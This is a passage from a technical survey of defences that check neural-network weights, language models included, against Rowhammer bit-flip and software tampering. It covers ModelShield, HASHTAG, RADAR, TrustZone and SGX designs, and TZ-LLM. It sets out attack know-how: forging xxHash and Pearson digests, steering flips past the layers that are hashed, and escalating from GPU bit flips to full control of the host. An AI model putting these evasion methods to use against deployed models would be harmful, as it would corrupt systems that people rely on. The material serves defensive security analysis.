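The measured gain with xxHash was a factor of 60. The formula leaves out the time to start the threads and collect their results, and it assumes the GPU has a free thread for every chunk. It also treats each chunk's digest as a full block, but a SHA-256 digest fills only half of one, so slightly more than √n chunks would be best. A third level would cut the example to about 97 steps but add another round of coordination.

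Guo and colleagues did not time SHA-256 with the tree. If the tree sped up SHA-256 as much as it did xxHash, the check would take about 2.7 ms on VGG-11 (13% of inference time) and 1.1 ms on MobileNetV2 (6%). This rough estimate suggests that a cryptographic hash might be fast enough for a server after all.

### Can Rowhammer restore a weight?

Checking the weights after inference works only if the attacker cannot restore the original weights before the hashing starts. Guo and colleagues argue that Rowhammer cannot restore them, because it can flip each memory cell in only one direction, either from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

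The argument depends on how DRAM stores a bit. A charged capacitor represents 1 in some cells, called true-cells, and 0 in others, called anti-cells. If hammering only drains charge, it can flip a true-cell from 1 to 0 and an anti-cell from 0 to 1, and only an ordinary write can reverse either flip.

Guo and colleagues cite two papers for this. *Protecting Page Tables from RowHammer Attacks using Monotonic Pointers in DRAM True-Cells* (Wu, Sherwood and colleagues, 2019) builds a defence on true-cells. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) provides the measurements, from tests that found flips in 110 of 129 DDR3 memory modules. More than 90% of the flips went from 1 to 0 in modules from two manufacturers, while flips in modules from the third were split evenly between the two directions. Nearly every cell that flipped did so in only one direction,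 which the argument depends on.

But Kim and colleagues found a few exceptions. One cell flipped from 0 to 1 when they hammered the row on one side, and from 1 to 0 when they hammered the row on the other. An attacker who found such a cell storing a bit of an important weight could hammer one row to corrupt the weight and the other to restore it.

Later measurements suggest that such cells are more common in newer memory. *Are We Susceptible to Rowhammer?* (2020), a study for cloud providers, and *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (2025) both report bit flips in both directions. These results alone do not refute the argument, since different cells could flip in each direction.

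*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) looks at individual cells in DDR4 modules from three manufacturers. In the layout these chips use, repeatedly activating one of a cell's two neighbouring rows pushes electrons into the cell and turns a 1 into a 0, while repeatedly activating the other draws electrons out and turns a 0 into a 1. The two neighbours' roles alternate along the row of cells, so repeatedly activating just one of them flips some bits from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0.

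Attackers usually hammer both neighbours because this takes far fewer activations. When the researchers did so 1.28 million times, 1.5% to 6.8% of the positions that flipped did so in both directions, averaged over each module's rows. The rest flipped in only one direction. The direction depends mainly on where tiny defects in the silicon trap electrons.

If about 0.05% of cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer, the figure Roy and colleagues give, VGG-11's largest layer would contain about 9,400 vulnerable bits, of which 140 to 640 might flip both ways. This rough estimate combines percentages from different experiments, so the true number could be quite different, but it is unlikely to be zero.

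The attacker would also have to corrupt the weight before the network reads it and restore it before ModelShield hashes it. At about 50 nanoseconds per activation, 1.28 million activations take 64 ms, three times as long as a VGG-11 inference. Some cells flip after far fewer activations, but none of these studies tried to flip a weight and restore it in time. The argument that a flip can never be undone is wrong, but undoing one before the hash still looks very difficult.

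These results are for DDR3 and DDR4, while ModelShield's weights are in graphics memory. Lin and colleagues recorded the direction of eight flips on an Nvidia A6000 card. Six went from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, and one memory bank had flips in both directions. Eight flips are too few to tell whether a single cell can flip in both directions.

A larger test should now be possible, because a newer attack called GPUThor produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia cards with error correction switched off, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*. *GPUThor* (2026) also considers an attacker who takes turns with the victim on a shared GPU. If the attacker's turn fell between the inference and the check, the attacker would have more time to restore the weights.

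### Can Rowhammer forge a digest?

An attacker who cannot restore the weights might try to change the stored digest to match the altered ones. Guo and colleagues put the chance of success at 1 in 2¹²⁷ for SHA-256. They do not show the calculation, but it probably goes as follows. Since changing a weight alters about half of the digest's 256 bits, the attacker has to flip about 128 particular bits, some from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0. A digest is short enough to lie within one memory row, and Guo and colleagues assume that all cells in a row flip in the same direction. The chance that all 128 bits need the same direction is

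2 × (1/2)¹²⁸ = 1/2¹²⁷

The assumption about rows was nearly true of the memory that Kim and colleagues tested. In one module, true-cells and anti-cells alternated in groups of 512 rows, and more than 99.7% of the flips in each group went in the expected direction. But it is not true of the newer chips tested in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance*, where flips in both directions occur within one row.

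The conclusion still holds, because so few cells are vulnerable. If 0.05% of cells can flip and they are scattered at random, the chance that 128 particular cells are all vulnerable is about 1 in 10⁴²². Even for xxHash's shorter digest, where about 32 bits have to change, it is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁶. An attacker can improve these odds by trying different weights and memory locations, but not nearly enough to make the attack practical.

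### Software that can write to memory

Both arguments assume an attacker who can only flip bits. A software attacker who can write to the weights has easier options. They can keep a copy of the original weights, replace them with altered ones for an important input, and restore the originals as soon as the network has finished. The check then passes, however strong the hash function is.

To keep the altered weights in memory, the attacker can replace the reference digest with a new one, since ModelShield uses no secret key, or change the checking program so that it always reports a match.

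Treating this attacker as separate from the one who uses Rowhammer was reasonable in 2021 but is harder to justify now. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how to flip bits in a GPU's page tables. The attacker could then read and write any GPU memory, change the code running there and eventually take control of the main processor's operating system. A program that starts with Rowhammer alone can therefore gain all the abilities that ModelShield's security arguments exclude.

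Nvidia recommended turning on the memory's error correction as a defence. TechRadar reports that this stopped GPUHammer and GPUBreach, but that GPUThor bypassed it on four workstation card models and gave the attacker full control of the host computer. Error correction reduced the number of bit flips but did not eliminate them.

### Why a fast hash is not enough

If the reference digest and the checking program were both safe from the attacker, SHA-256 would detect any altered weights left in memory. With xxHash, an attacker can use simple arithmetic to alter the weights without changing the digest.

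The 64-bit version of xxHash reads the data in blocks of 32 bytes and keeps four running values, each updated with 8 bytes from every block. To update a value, it multiplies the 8 new bytes by a constant, adds the product to the value, rotates the bits and multiplies by another constant. These operations are all reversible, so an attacker who has changed some weights can calculate which 8 bytes in the next block will restore a running value to what it would have been with the original weights. Restoring all four values takes 32 bytes, or 32 8-bit weights. VGG-11's largest layer has more than two million weights, so the attacker can replace almost the whole layer and still get the original digest.

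Guo and colleagues chose xxHash because, they argue, a defence against Rowhammer needs a digest that changes unpredictably when a bit flips, but does not need to withstand someone who can choose the data freely. That is a sensible trade-off for the attacker they had in mind, because Rowhammer cannot write 8 chosen bytes.

Still, a 64-bit digest gives a smaller security margin than SHA-256. An attacker who has mapped the vulnerable memory cells could search on their own computer for a combination of bit flips that leaves the digest unchanged. A blind search would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, and xxHash's reversible steps would probably allow a shorter one. Guo and colleagues did not test this attack.

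GMAC and Poly1305, two standard keyed functions for making authentication tags, need much less computation than SHA-256 on many processors, and an attacker without the key cannot calculate the compensating bytes. Guo and colleagues considered a keyed hash but rejected it because keeping the key on the chip would have required changing the hardware.

### Moving the check into a secure world

TrustZone provides a place for such a key on existing processors. If the secure world held the reference digests and ran the check, a compromised kernel could no longer overwrite the digests or replace the checking program. Even a network with a hundred layers would need little more than 3 KB of protected memory for its digests.

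A software attacker could restore the original weights before the check unless the secure world also blocked writes to them from the start of the inference until the end of the hashing.

The move would also give up the GPU's parallel hashing, which made ModelShield fast by spreading the work over hundreds of threads. An OP-TEE trusted application can use only one processor core, so it would hash the chunks one after another, and the tree would save no time. VGG-11's convolutional layers, which hold nearly all its weights, come to about 9.2 MB. At Mao and Chang's rate of 15 MB per second, hashing them would take about 600 ms, compared with 0.37 ms for xxHash and the tree on the GPU. The hash functions and hardware differ, and a newer processor would narrow the gap but not remove the one-core limit.

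As a compromise, the GPU could hash the chunks and the secure world could combine the results. For VGG-11's largest layer, the secure world would then hash only 192 digests, about 6 KB. But an attacker who controls the GPU could return the digests of the original chunks whatever weights the network used. Adding a fresh random number to each check would prevent the attacker from reusing old digests, but they could still calculate new ones from an intact copy of the weights. The secure world can rely on the GPU's digests only if it controls the GPU's code and memory while the check runs, which makes the GPU part of the trusted computing base.

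## HASHTAG: hashing only the most sensitive layers

ModelShield hashes every layer and needs a GPU to do it quickly. A device that hashes on its main processor can save time by hashing fewer weights. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) hashes only the layers that a bit-flip attack is most likely to hit, which numbered one to five in the tested networks. It hashes these layers on the main processor at every inference, while the network runs. If a digest differs from its reference, it raises an alarm and the user reloads the weights.

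Like ModelShield, HASHTAG does not use a TEE. It defends against an attacker who can flip any bits in DRAM but cannot reach the processor's on-chip memory, where HASHTAG keeps the reference digests. The attacker also knows the network's weights, the hash function and which layers HASHTAG hashes.

### How HASHTAG chooses the layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar considered an attacker who flips one bit at a time. The attacker finds the bit with the largest gradient in each layer, tests these candidates, and flips the one that raises the network's error the most. The attacker repeats this until the network's accuracy is no better than chance.

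To predict which layers this attack will hit, they estimate how much the error would change if a weight changed its sign. They chose a sign change because most of the attack's flips caused one. For a weight p and an error L, the sensitivity is

S(p) = (L(p) − L(−p))²

Computing this directly would mean running the network again for every weight. The gradient ∂L/∂p gives a quick approximation. A sign change moves the weight by 2p, so the error changes by about 2p·∂L/∂p, and

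S(p) ≈ 4·(p·∂L/∂p)²

A single backward pass, the step that computes gradients during training, supplies everything the formula needs. Javaheripi and Koushanfar used 20 training images per class. A layer's score is the average of its five highest sensitivities, because the attack flipped, on average, at most about five bits in any one layer. The developer then hashes the layers with the highest scores.

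The formula underestimates the sensitivity of small weights. Suppose one weight is 0.05 with a gradient of −2, and another is 1.00 with a gradient of −0.2. Changing their signs would raise the error by about 0.2 and 0.4, so the second weight looks more sensitive. But with a scale factor of 0.01, flipping the top bit lowers either weight by 1.28, which by the same approximation raises the error by 2.56 for the first weight and only 0.26 for the second. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) found in *RADAR* that the attack tends to target small weights, with 84% of its flips on ResNet-20 hitting weights with stored values between −32 and 32.

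Even so, the scores correctly identified the two layers of ResNet-20 that the attack hit most often, numbers 1 and 7.

### An 8-bit hash

HASHTAG uses the Pearson hash, which produces a digest of only one byte. The developer first makes a table T that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. The hash function keeps a running value h and updates it with each byte x of the weights:

h ← T(h ⊕ x)

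The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If h is 00000011 and x is 00000101, the result is 00000110, which is 6 in decimal, so the new value of h is the table entry at position 6. After the last weight, h is the layer's digest.

The developer also chooses a secret order in which to read the weights. For example, a convolutional layer's weights form a four-dimensional array, and the developer could start with any of the four dimensions. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows neither this order nor the reference digests.

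If only one weight in a hashed layer changes, the digest always changes. The altered byte leads to a different table entry, and because no number occurs twice in the table, the running values for the original and altered weights stay different until the end.

When two weights are altered, the second can cancel the effect of the first, but only at one of its 256 possible values. A random change therefore has a 1/256 chance, or about 0.4%, of going unnoticed. Javaheripi and Koushanfar confirmed this by changing between 2 and 16 random bytes in a sequence of 1,000.

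If at least two weights change in each of k hashed layers, all k digests have to match by chance. The probability of a miss is

P = (1/256)^k

The chance of a miss is 1 in 65,536 for two layers and about 1 in 17 million for three. The paper calls P a lower bound on detection, but the chance of detection is 1 − P. The count k includes only the hashed layers in which the attacker changed several weights, so with five hashed layers, an attacker who puts all the flips into one of them still has a 1 in 256 chance of escaping detection.

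Repeating the check doesn't improve these odds, because the same altered weights produce the same digest each time. A change that escapes the first check will escape every later one until the developer changes the table or the order. The bound also doesn't cover changes to layers that HASHTAG does not hash.

### Detection rates and overhead

Javaheripi and Koushanfar tested HASHTAG on six image classifiers with 8-bit weights. They ran the published attack code 50 times on each network, each time until accuracy fell to the level of guessing. They measured the times on a Jetson TX2, a small Nvidia computer with Arm processor cores and a GPU. The table shows how many layers they had to hash to detect every attack:

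| Network | Layers | Average flips | Hashed layers | Inference on GPU | Hashing | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 11 | 90 | 1 | 110.7 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.3 KB |
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 59.4 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.5 KB |
| AlexNet | 8 | 25 | 1 | 240.7 ms | 1.3 ms | 0.3 KB |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 198.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 0.5 KB |
| ResNet-34 | 37 | 9 | 3 | 229.7 ms | 1.8 ms | 0.8 KB |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 3 | 5 | 182.2 ms | 0.1 ms | 1.3 KB |

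Hashing took less than 1% of the inference time on every network. Each hashed layer needs 257 bytes of storage, one for the digest and 256 for the table, but layers can share a table. There were no false alarms, because unaltered weights always produce the same digest. An earlier detector based on a trained classifier raised an alarm for 12% of intact ResNet-20 models.

Changing a single weight in a hashed layer is enough to reveal an attack, so attacks with many flips are easier to detect. Attacks on VGG-11 needed 90 flips, and hashing one layer detected all of them. On MobileNetV2, where attacks needed only three flips, hashing three layers still missed about 4% of them. Fifty attacks without a miss is a fairly small sample, so the true miss rate could still be as high as 6%.

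The low overhead comes mainly from leaving most weights unchecked. AlexNet has about 61 million weights. Even if a 2 GHz processor core hashed one byte per clock cycle, it could cover only 2.6 million of them in 1.3 ms, or about 4%.

*AccHashtag* (Javaheripi, Chang and Koushanfar, 2022) keeps the method and adds a hashing circuit for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a developer can reconfigure. The circuit computes the digests while the network runs, so the main processor doesn't have to. The Pearson hash suits it well because each step needs only an exclusive-or and a table lookup. *AccHashtag* still hashes only the layers that the sensitivity analysis selects, but a developer could use the faster hashing to cover more layers.

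### Searching for a change that keeps the digest

The odds of 1 in 256 apply to an attacker who flips bits without regard to the digest. An attacker who knows the table and the order can try combinations of flips on their own computer until one leaves the digest unchanged. For one layer, this takes about 256 attempts on average. If the flips affect several hashed layers, the attacker can search for each layer separately. Five layers then take about 1,280 attempts instead of about a trillion (256⁵).

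Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that the table need not be secret, because an attacker who has it still cannot reproduce the digests without the order. The protection depends on how many orders are possible. If the developer only chooses the sequence in which to go through the four dimensions of the array, there are 24. An attacker could guess one and search for flips that leave the digest unchanged under that order. With about four billion attempts (256⁴), they could find flips that work for four of the 24 orders at once, which gives a one in six chance of escaping detection. A completely random order would rule out such guessing, but it would be slower because the processor would have to jump around in memory.

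HASHTAG's hashing function is part of an ordinary program, so a software attacker who controls the kernel can read the order from it instead of guessing.

If the hashing ran in TrustZone's secure world, the kernel couldn't access the order or the table. OP-TEE's limit of one core per application would matter less than for ModelShield, because HASHTAG doesn't depend on a GPU for its speed. But with an 8-bit digest, a blind guess still succeeds once in 256 attempts. If the device reloaded the weights after each failure without raising an alert, an attacker could keep trying. At roughly five seconds per flip and two flips per attempt, 256 attempts would take about 43 minutes.

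A longer digest would prevent both the search and the guessing, and would take little time to compute. Layers 1 and 7 of ResNet-20 together have fewer than 7,000 weights. Hashing them with SHA-256 would take less than half a millisecond at the 15 MB per second that Mao and Chang measured on a Raspberry Pi.

### Attacks on other layers

An attacker can also avoid the hashed layers, and then the length of the digest makes no difference. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers HASHTAG hashes, but the attack code in their experiments did not use this information. Adding it would be easy, because the code already compares one candidate bit from each layer and would only have to skip those from the hashed layers. The attacker might need more flips to do the same damage, but the experiments don't show how many. On MobileNetV2, the attacker would have 48 of the 53 layers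 to choose from.

Other attacks miss the hashed layers even though they weren't designed to evade HASHTAG. TBT and TA-LBF, which make a network misclassify chosen images instead of ruining its accuracy, flip bits in the final layer, according to *Aegis* (2023). In ResNet-20, HASHTAG hashes only layers 1 and 7 of 20, so it would not detect a change to the last one. The developer could hash the final layer as well, but attackers can adapt to that too. One earlier defence adds extra classifiers inside the network so it can produce an output before the final layer. When *Aegis* tested versions of the two attacks that also flip bits in those classifiers, both defeated the defence, and under one of them the defended network was more vulnerable than an undefended one.

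*A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024) describes an attack that selects bits by the size of the weights instead of the gradients, and finds that it exposes different layers. It suggests adding a second sensitivity measure, based on weight size, to HASHTAG. That would help against this attack, but the developer would need another measure for an attack that selects bits in a different way.

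The vulnerable layers can also depend on the memory chip. Roy and colleagues use Rowhammer to implant hidden behaviours in a network. They first map which cells of a chip can flip, then choose the 4 KB pages of weights where those flips would be most useful. On an 8-bit version of the image classifier VGG-16, they needed between 22 and 48 of the network's 3,657 pages, depending on the chip. A developer who ships the same model on thousands of devices cannot know in advance which pages an attacker would choose on each. The attacker could also avoid any page that contains hashed weights and still have plenty of others to choose from.

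HASHTAG is least prepared for an attack on parameters other than the weights. Developers who store weights as 8-bit integers usually keep a few small sets of other parameters in a more precise format. These include biases, which the network adds to a layer's outputs, and normalisation parameters, which keep the outputs within a suitable range. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped random bits in six networks, five that classify images and one that recognises spoken words. Measured by the squared difference in the network's output, a flip in a typical bias array had 65 to 12,000 times as much effect as a flip in a typical weight array.

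Most of this difference comes from the storage format. A bias is usually a 32-bit integer, so flipping bit k changes it by 2^k steps, up to about two billion. The network adds the same bias to every output of a channel, so one flip can push the whole channel to its limit for every input.

An attacker who targets these parameters doesn't need to know any weights or gradients. Abumandour and colleagues choose target parameters by size and format, and accept a flip in any bit of a target. When they could place the flips freely, at least 81.5% of their attacks on each of ten models, including four language models, reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The successful attacks typically needed no more than 24 flips. They also used Rowhammer to attack the four language models on a real computer whose memory had built-in protection, and the typical attack on each model reduced it to guessing.

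Javaheripi and Koushanfar include biases in their sensitivity formula, but their hashing example covers only a layer's array of weights. Hashing the biases and normalisation parameters too would take little extra computation, because they occupy so little memory. In the six image and speech classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues measured, the 8-bit weight arrays held between 90.3% and 99.8% of all parameter bits. A developer could therefore hash all the other parameters at every inference with less than a tenth of the computation needed to hash the whole network.

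### RADAR's two bits for every group of weights

RADAR covers all the layers but stores much less information about each weight. It divides each layer's weights into groups of between 8 and 512 and adds up the weights in each group. From the sum M, it keeps two bits:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

Flipping the top bit of one weight changes the sum M by 128, which always changes S_B. Two such flips in a group change M by 256, and therefore change S_A, if they move M in the same direction, but they cancel out if they move it in opposite directions.

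RADAR makes this cancellation harder to arrange. Before adding up the weights, it reverses the signs of some of them according to a secret 16-bit key, so the attacker can't tell whether two flips will cancel. It also forms each group from weights that are far apart in the layer, and the spacing can be secret too. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who adds ten extra flips to cancel the original ten. RADAR detected about as many flips as before when it used the spacing, but missed many more without it.

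Against the ordinary attack, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the 10 flips on ResNet-18. It then sets every weight in an affected group to zero, which does little harm because most weights are already close to zero. The ten flips had reduced accuracy from about 70% to 0.18%, and zeroing the affected groups restored it to 60–66%, depending on group size. In a simulation, RADAR added 1.8% to inference time on ResNet-18 and 5.3% on ResNet-20. It checks the weights as the processor fetches them from DRAM, so less time passes between check and use than if they were hashed separately.

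HASHTAG is faster than RADAR, but by less than its published comparison suggests. Javaheripi and Koushanfar put the difference at 175 to 183 times, based on each check's share of inference time on a CPU. But ResNet-20 inference took 662 ms on their CPU and 66 ms in Li and colleagues' simulation of RADAR, so a check of the same length would be a much smaller share of inference time on the slower CPU. HASHTAG took about 0.2 ms to check eight layers of ResNet-20, compared with 3.5 ms for RADAR, so it was roughly 18 times as fast. Even this comparison is rough because the processors differ.

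Two bits per group also give limited protection. Flipping the second-highest bit of a weight changes the sum by 64, which RADAR detects only about half the time. Li and colleagues found that an attacker would need about 30 such flips on ResNet-20 to do as much damage as ten flips of the top bit. RADAR would almost certainly detect at least one of the 30, but would repair only about half of them. Storing a third bit per group solves this but takes more storage.

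RADAR also has to protect its check bits, so it stores them on the processor chip. *DeepNcode* (2024) points out that an attacker who could reach them would need only one additional flip to defeat the check. The attacker would have to flip about four particular bits in HASHTAG's 8-bit digest, or about 128 in a SHA-256 digest. RADAR's checksums cover only the 8-bit weights, so the developer would have to protect the biases separately here too.

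### Checking a different part each time

A device can also cover the whole network by checking a different part of it at each inference, much as PracAttest samples the kernel. Suppose that it hashes a randomly chosen fraction f of the weights each time, using a digest long enough to rule out chance matches. The probability that one altered block escapes r checks is

P = (1 − f)^r

If the device hashes a tenth of the weights in each check, the chance that the altered block goes undetected is 35% after ten checks and 1% after 44. If 18 blocks are altered instead of one, a single check has about a 15% chance of missing all of them.

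If the device checks the blocks in a fixed order instead, it is certain to find a lasting change within ten inferences. A software attacker could predict this order and restore each block just before the device checks it. A Rowhammer attacker would find that very difficult, so a fixed order is the better choice if Rowhammer is the only threat.

Both methods eventually find a change in a layer that HASHTAG leaves unhashed, where HASHTAG would never detect it, but they may find it too late. If each check covers a tenth of the weights and one block has been altered, the device gives an average of nine answers using the altered block before a random check finds it, and at most nine if it checks the blocks in a fixed order.

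A developer can combine the two approaches by hashing the biases and the most sensitive layers at every inference, along with a different tenth of the remaining weights each time. At Mao and Chang's rate, this would cut the hashing time for VGG-11 from about 600 ms to a little over 60 ms.

Whether a delay of up to ten inferences is acceptable depends on how the device uses its outputs. An air pollution sensor could hold its readings until it has checked all the weights, and discard them if it finds a change. Discarding an output does not help once a face-recognition lock has used it to open the door.

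## Verifying weights as they enter secure memory, from small networks to language models

ModelShield and HASHTAG check weights in ordinary memory, but inference reads them from there separately, so a software attacker can alter them between the two reads. A secure world can prevent this by copying the weights into its own memory, checking the copy and running the network from it. Most networks don't fit in secure memory, so the device has to copy and check them piece by piece.

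### One layer at a time on a Raspberry Pi

A prototype from 2021 works this way on a Raspberry Pi 3 Model B with OP-TEE. The weights stay encrypted in memory that both worlds share. Each prediction has five steps:

1. The application gives the secure world the addresses of the input, the encrypted weights and an authentication tag.
2. The secure world decrypts the first layer's weights into secure memory and includes them in a running tag calculation.
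3. It computes the layer's output and erases the decrypted weights.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each remaining layer.
5. It compares the finished tag with the stored one, and releases the prediction only if they match.

The prototype therefore checks all the weights at every inference. It leaves the stored weights in ordinary memory and makes the comparison in the secure world, using a keyed tag instead of a hash. It also runs the network in the secure world, so it can withhold the prediction after a mismatch. A compromised kernel could still forge a prediction unless the secure world encrypts its output and attaches a tag that the recipient checks.

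The board had 7 MB of secure memory available. The developers tested three image classifiers: LeNet (191.1 KB of weights), VGG-7 (274.5 KB) and a small network from the Darknet software library (3.1 MB). The Darknet network could not run with all its weights loaded at once, even though they took up less than half of the 7 MB. Convolutional layers also need a lot of working memory, because the software usually copies overlapping patches of the input into one large matrix before multiplying. Loading one layer at a time made the network fit.

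Predictions took about 2 to 10 times as long as they did unprotected in the normal world. This was about a tenth of the time taken by an older method that entered the secure world separately for each layer. The developers attribute the speedup to switching worlds less often. But Wan and colleagues measured only a few microseconds per switch, so the older method probably also lost time setting up each call and copying data.

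Some of the remaining overhead is unavoidable in this design because the secure world has to decrypt every weight again for every prediction. Decrypting again also means that a bit flip in the decrypted copy affects at most one prediction. The tag would not detect such a flip, but a Rowhammer attacker would have to cause it while the affected layer is running. A flip in the stored, encrypted weights lasts longer, but the tag detects it.

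### How the tag covers every layer

The prototype uses AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and produces a tag. GCM encrypts each 16-byte block of weights by XORing it with 16 random-looking bytes that AES generates from a counter. The counter goes up by one for each block, so the secure world can stop at the end of any layer and continue from there later.

For the tag, GCM keeps a 16-byte running value Y, which starts at zero. It updates Y with each 16-byte block C of encrypted weights:

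Y ← (Y ⊕ C) · H

H is a secret value derived from the key, and the dot stands for multiplication in a finite field, a number system with 2¹²⁸ elements. After the last block, GCM mixes in the length of the data and another secret value to produce the tag. Between layers, the secure world only has to store Y and the counter.

An attacker who changes one block can't calculate how to compensate in a later one, because the necessary change depends on H. The 3.1 MB network has about 194,000 blocks, and at that length an altered version has at most about a 1 in 2¹¹⁰ chance of passing. This bound holds only if the developer never reuses a starting counter with the same key. If two versions of a model share both, an attacker can work out H and forge tags.

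Counter-mode encryption without an authentication tag would not stop a bit-flip attack. Flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, so a Rowhammer flip does as much damage as it would to unencrypted weights. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a circuit that decrypts weights on their way from DRAM to a neural accelerator. Its counter depends on the memory address, so an encrypted block moved to another address decrypts to noise. But the circuit does not check a tag, so it would pass a flipped bit on to the network.

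With a single tag at the end, the secure world computes with unverified weights until the last layer. That does little harm as long as it withholds the result until it has checked the tag, because the weights are only numbers to multiply. An unverified model configuration is more dangerous because its layer sizes determine how much memory the program reads and writes. The prototype decrypts the configuration first, but its developers don't mention a separate tag for it. The secure world should verify the configuration before using it.

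*TrustZone as a Secure Tensor Processor* divides the data into tiles small enough to fit in less than 2 MB of secure memory, and protects everything outside that memory with encryption and HMAC. With a separate tag for each tile, a device can reject altered weights before computing with them. Each tag must also cover the tile's position in the network, or an attacker could swap two tiles that both have valid tags.

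### Reading every byte only once

Working on a copy closes the check-to-use gap only if the secure world reads each byte of shared memory exactly once. If the program reads a block once to update the tag and again to decrypt it, a compromised kernel could supply the correct block for the first read and an altered one for the second. The tag would match, but the network would use the altered weights.

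The developers of the Raspberry Pi prototype don't discuss this risk. A safe program would first copy the encrypted block into secure memory, then decrypt it and update the tag from that copy. This takes a little more memory and time.

The same mistake is possible with files. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), a program running in a protected virtual machine reads the model file into memory, verifies it and builds the network's weights from those same bytes. The comparison version also verifies the file, but then lets the inference software open it again by its path. Someone who replaced the file after the check and before it was reopened would get altered weights into the network.

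In *Occlumency*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2019) measured the overhead of the extra copy. Their system uses Intel's SGX, which runs protected code in an isolated region of memory called an enclave. The weights stay unencrypted in ordinary memory. At every inference, one thread copies them into the enclave layer by layer, a second hashes each copy and compares the hash with a digest stored in the enclave, and a third runs the network. The system splits layers that are too large into blocks, each with its own digest.

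Lee and colleagues compared this method with two cheaper ones, against an attacker who changes the weights at different times:

| Method | Altered before the check | Altered after the check | Altered after the check, then restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Hash the weights in ordinary memory | Stopped | Sometimes detected | Missed |
| Copy the weights, then hash the copy | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

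If the enclave hashes the weights in ordinary memory, it can detect a change made after the check only at the next inference, and only if the change is still there. If the enclave instead uses a verified copy in secure memory, changing the original after the check does not affect the current inference.

Hashing the weights without copying them made inference only about 2% to 4% slower, because the hashing ran in parallel with the network. Copying them made inference 27% slower on average, so copying caused most of the slowdown, at least with the fast hash function the system used.

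That hash function was xxHash, which ModelShield also used. It is a poor choice here because the attacker is the cloud operator, who can write bytes to memory that keep the digest unchanged. A cryptographic hash or a keyed tag would prevent this but would probably take longer.

### Why some networks cost more to check

Occlumency slowed inference by an average of 72% compared with running the same network unprotected. GoogLeNet was only 22% slower, while AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 were 79% to 113% slower. These figures include other overhead from running in an enclave, but copying and hashing weights is a large part of the difference.

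A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, so a layer with a 224 by 224 output uses each weight 50,176 times per image. A fully connected layer, which links every input to every output, uses each weight once per image. Fully connected layers hold 96% of AlexNet's weights and 89% of VGG-16's, but only 15% of GoogLeNet's.

A simple formula shows the effect. Suppose that a layer has N one-byte weights and uses each of them r times, and that the processor does C multiplications per second and hashes B bytes per second. Computing the layer takes N·r/C seconds and hashing it takes N/B. The ratio of hashing time to computing time is

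C / (r·B)

The number of weights cancels out. On a processor that does 10 billion multiplications and hashes 100 million bytes per second, the ratio is 100/r. Hashing then adds 0.2% to the computation time of the convolutional layer above and about 51% to that of a layer with a 14 by 14 output. For a fully connected layer, hashing takes 100 times as long as the computation.

Processing several inputs together also raises r, but Occlumency could not do this easily because it had only about 85 MB of usable memory under SGX.

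When a language model processes a 512-token prompt in one pass, it uses most weights 512 times. When it generates the answer, it produces one token at a time and uses each weight about once per token. Checking the weights therefore adds little work relative to the computation during prompt processing, but a great deal during generation.

### TZ-LLM: language models in TrustZone

In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) run whole language models in the secure world. To stop people from copying a developer's model, they keep the model file encrypted in flash and decrypt the weights only in secure memory. They tested four models with 1.0 to 7.9 GB of 8-bit weights on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with 16 GB of memory.

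TZ-LLM doesn't reserve all that memory permanently. It enlarges the secure region when a request arrives:

1. The ordinary operating system clears a block of memory next to the secure region.
2. It reads encrypted weights from flash into the block.
3. The secure world extends the secure region over the block, which shuts out the normal world.
4. The secure world decrypts the weights where they are.

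Any integrity check has to come after step 3, because until then a compromised kernel could still change the block after it has been checked. Once the block is secure, the device can verify the weights without making a second copy.

Doing everything in sequence is slow. Llama 3 8B took 11.6 seconds to start on the prompt: about 4.2 seconds to clear the memory, 4.1 to read the weights, 0.9 to decrypt them and 2.3 to start the software.

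TZ-LLM hides most of this delay by loading later layers while the model computes with earlier ones. This works because a language model always uses its layers in the same order. If a processor core has a choice of tasks, it first does any computation that is ready, then prepares the weights the model will use soonest. TZ-LLM also splits long loading tasks into short ones, so they don't hold up a computation that becomes ready.

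After a request, TZ-LLM can leave some of the weights in secure memory for the next request. It keeps the earliest layers because the model can start computing with them while the others load. If the ordinary system needs memory back, TZ-LLM releases the last layers first, which also keeps the secure region contiguous.

The secure world can also take control of the board's neural accelerator to run its own jobs, then hand it back. The ordinary driver still handles scheduling and power, so the secure world's driver needs only about 1,000 lines instead of an estimated 60,000.

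On three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM cut the time to the first token by 76% to 91% compared with a simple version that loaded everything in sequence and had no accelerator. It took 5% to 28% longer to produce the first token than an unprotected system that also loaded the weights from flash for each request. After that, it produced tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly than the unprotected system.

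TZ-LLM compares less favorably with an unprotected system that already has the weights in memory. It took up to 8.5 times as long to produce the first token for some short prompts. For 512-token prompts, the difference was only 13% to 19%, because TZ-LLM did much more computation for each weight it loaded.

### What TZ-LLM verifies

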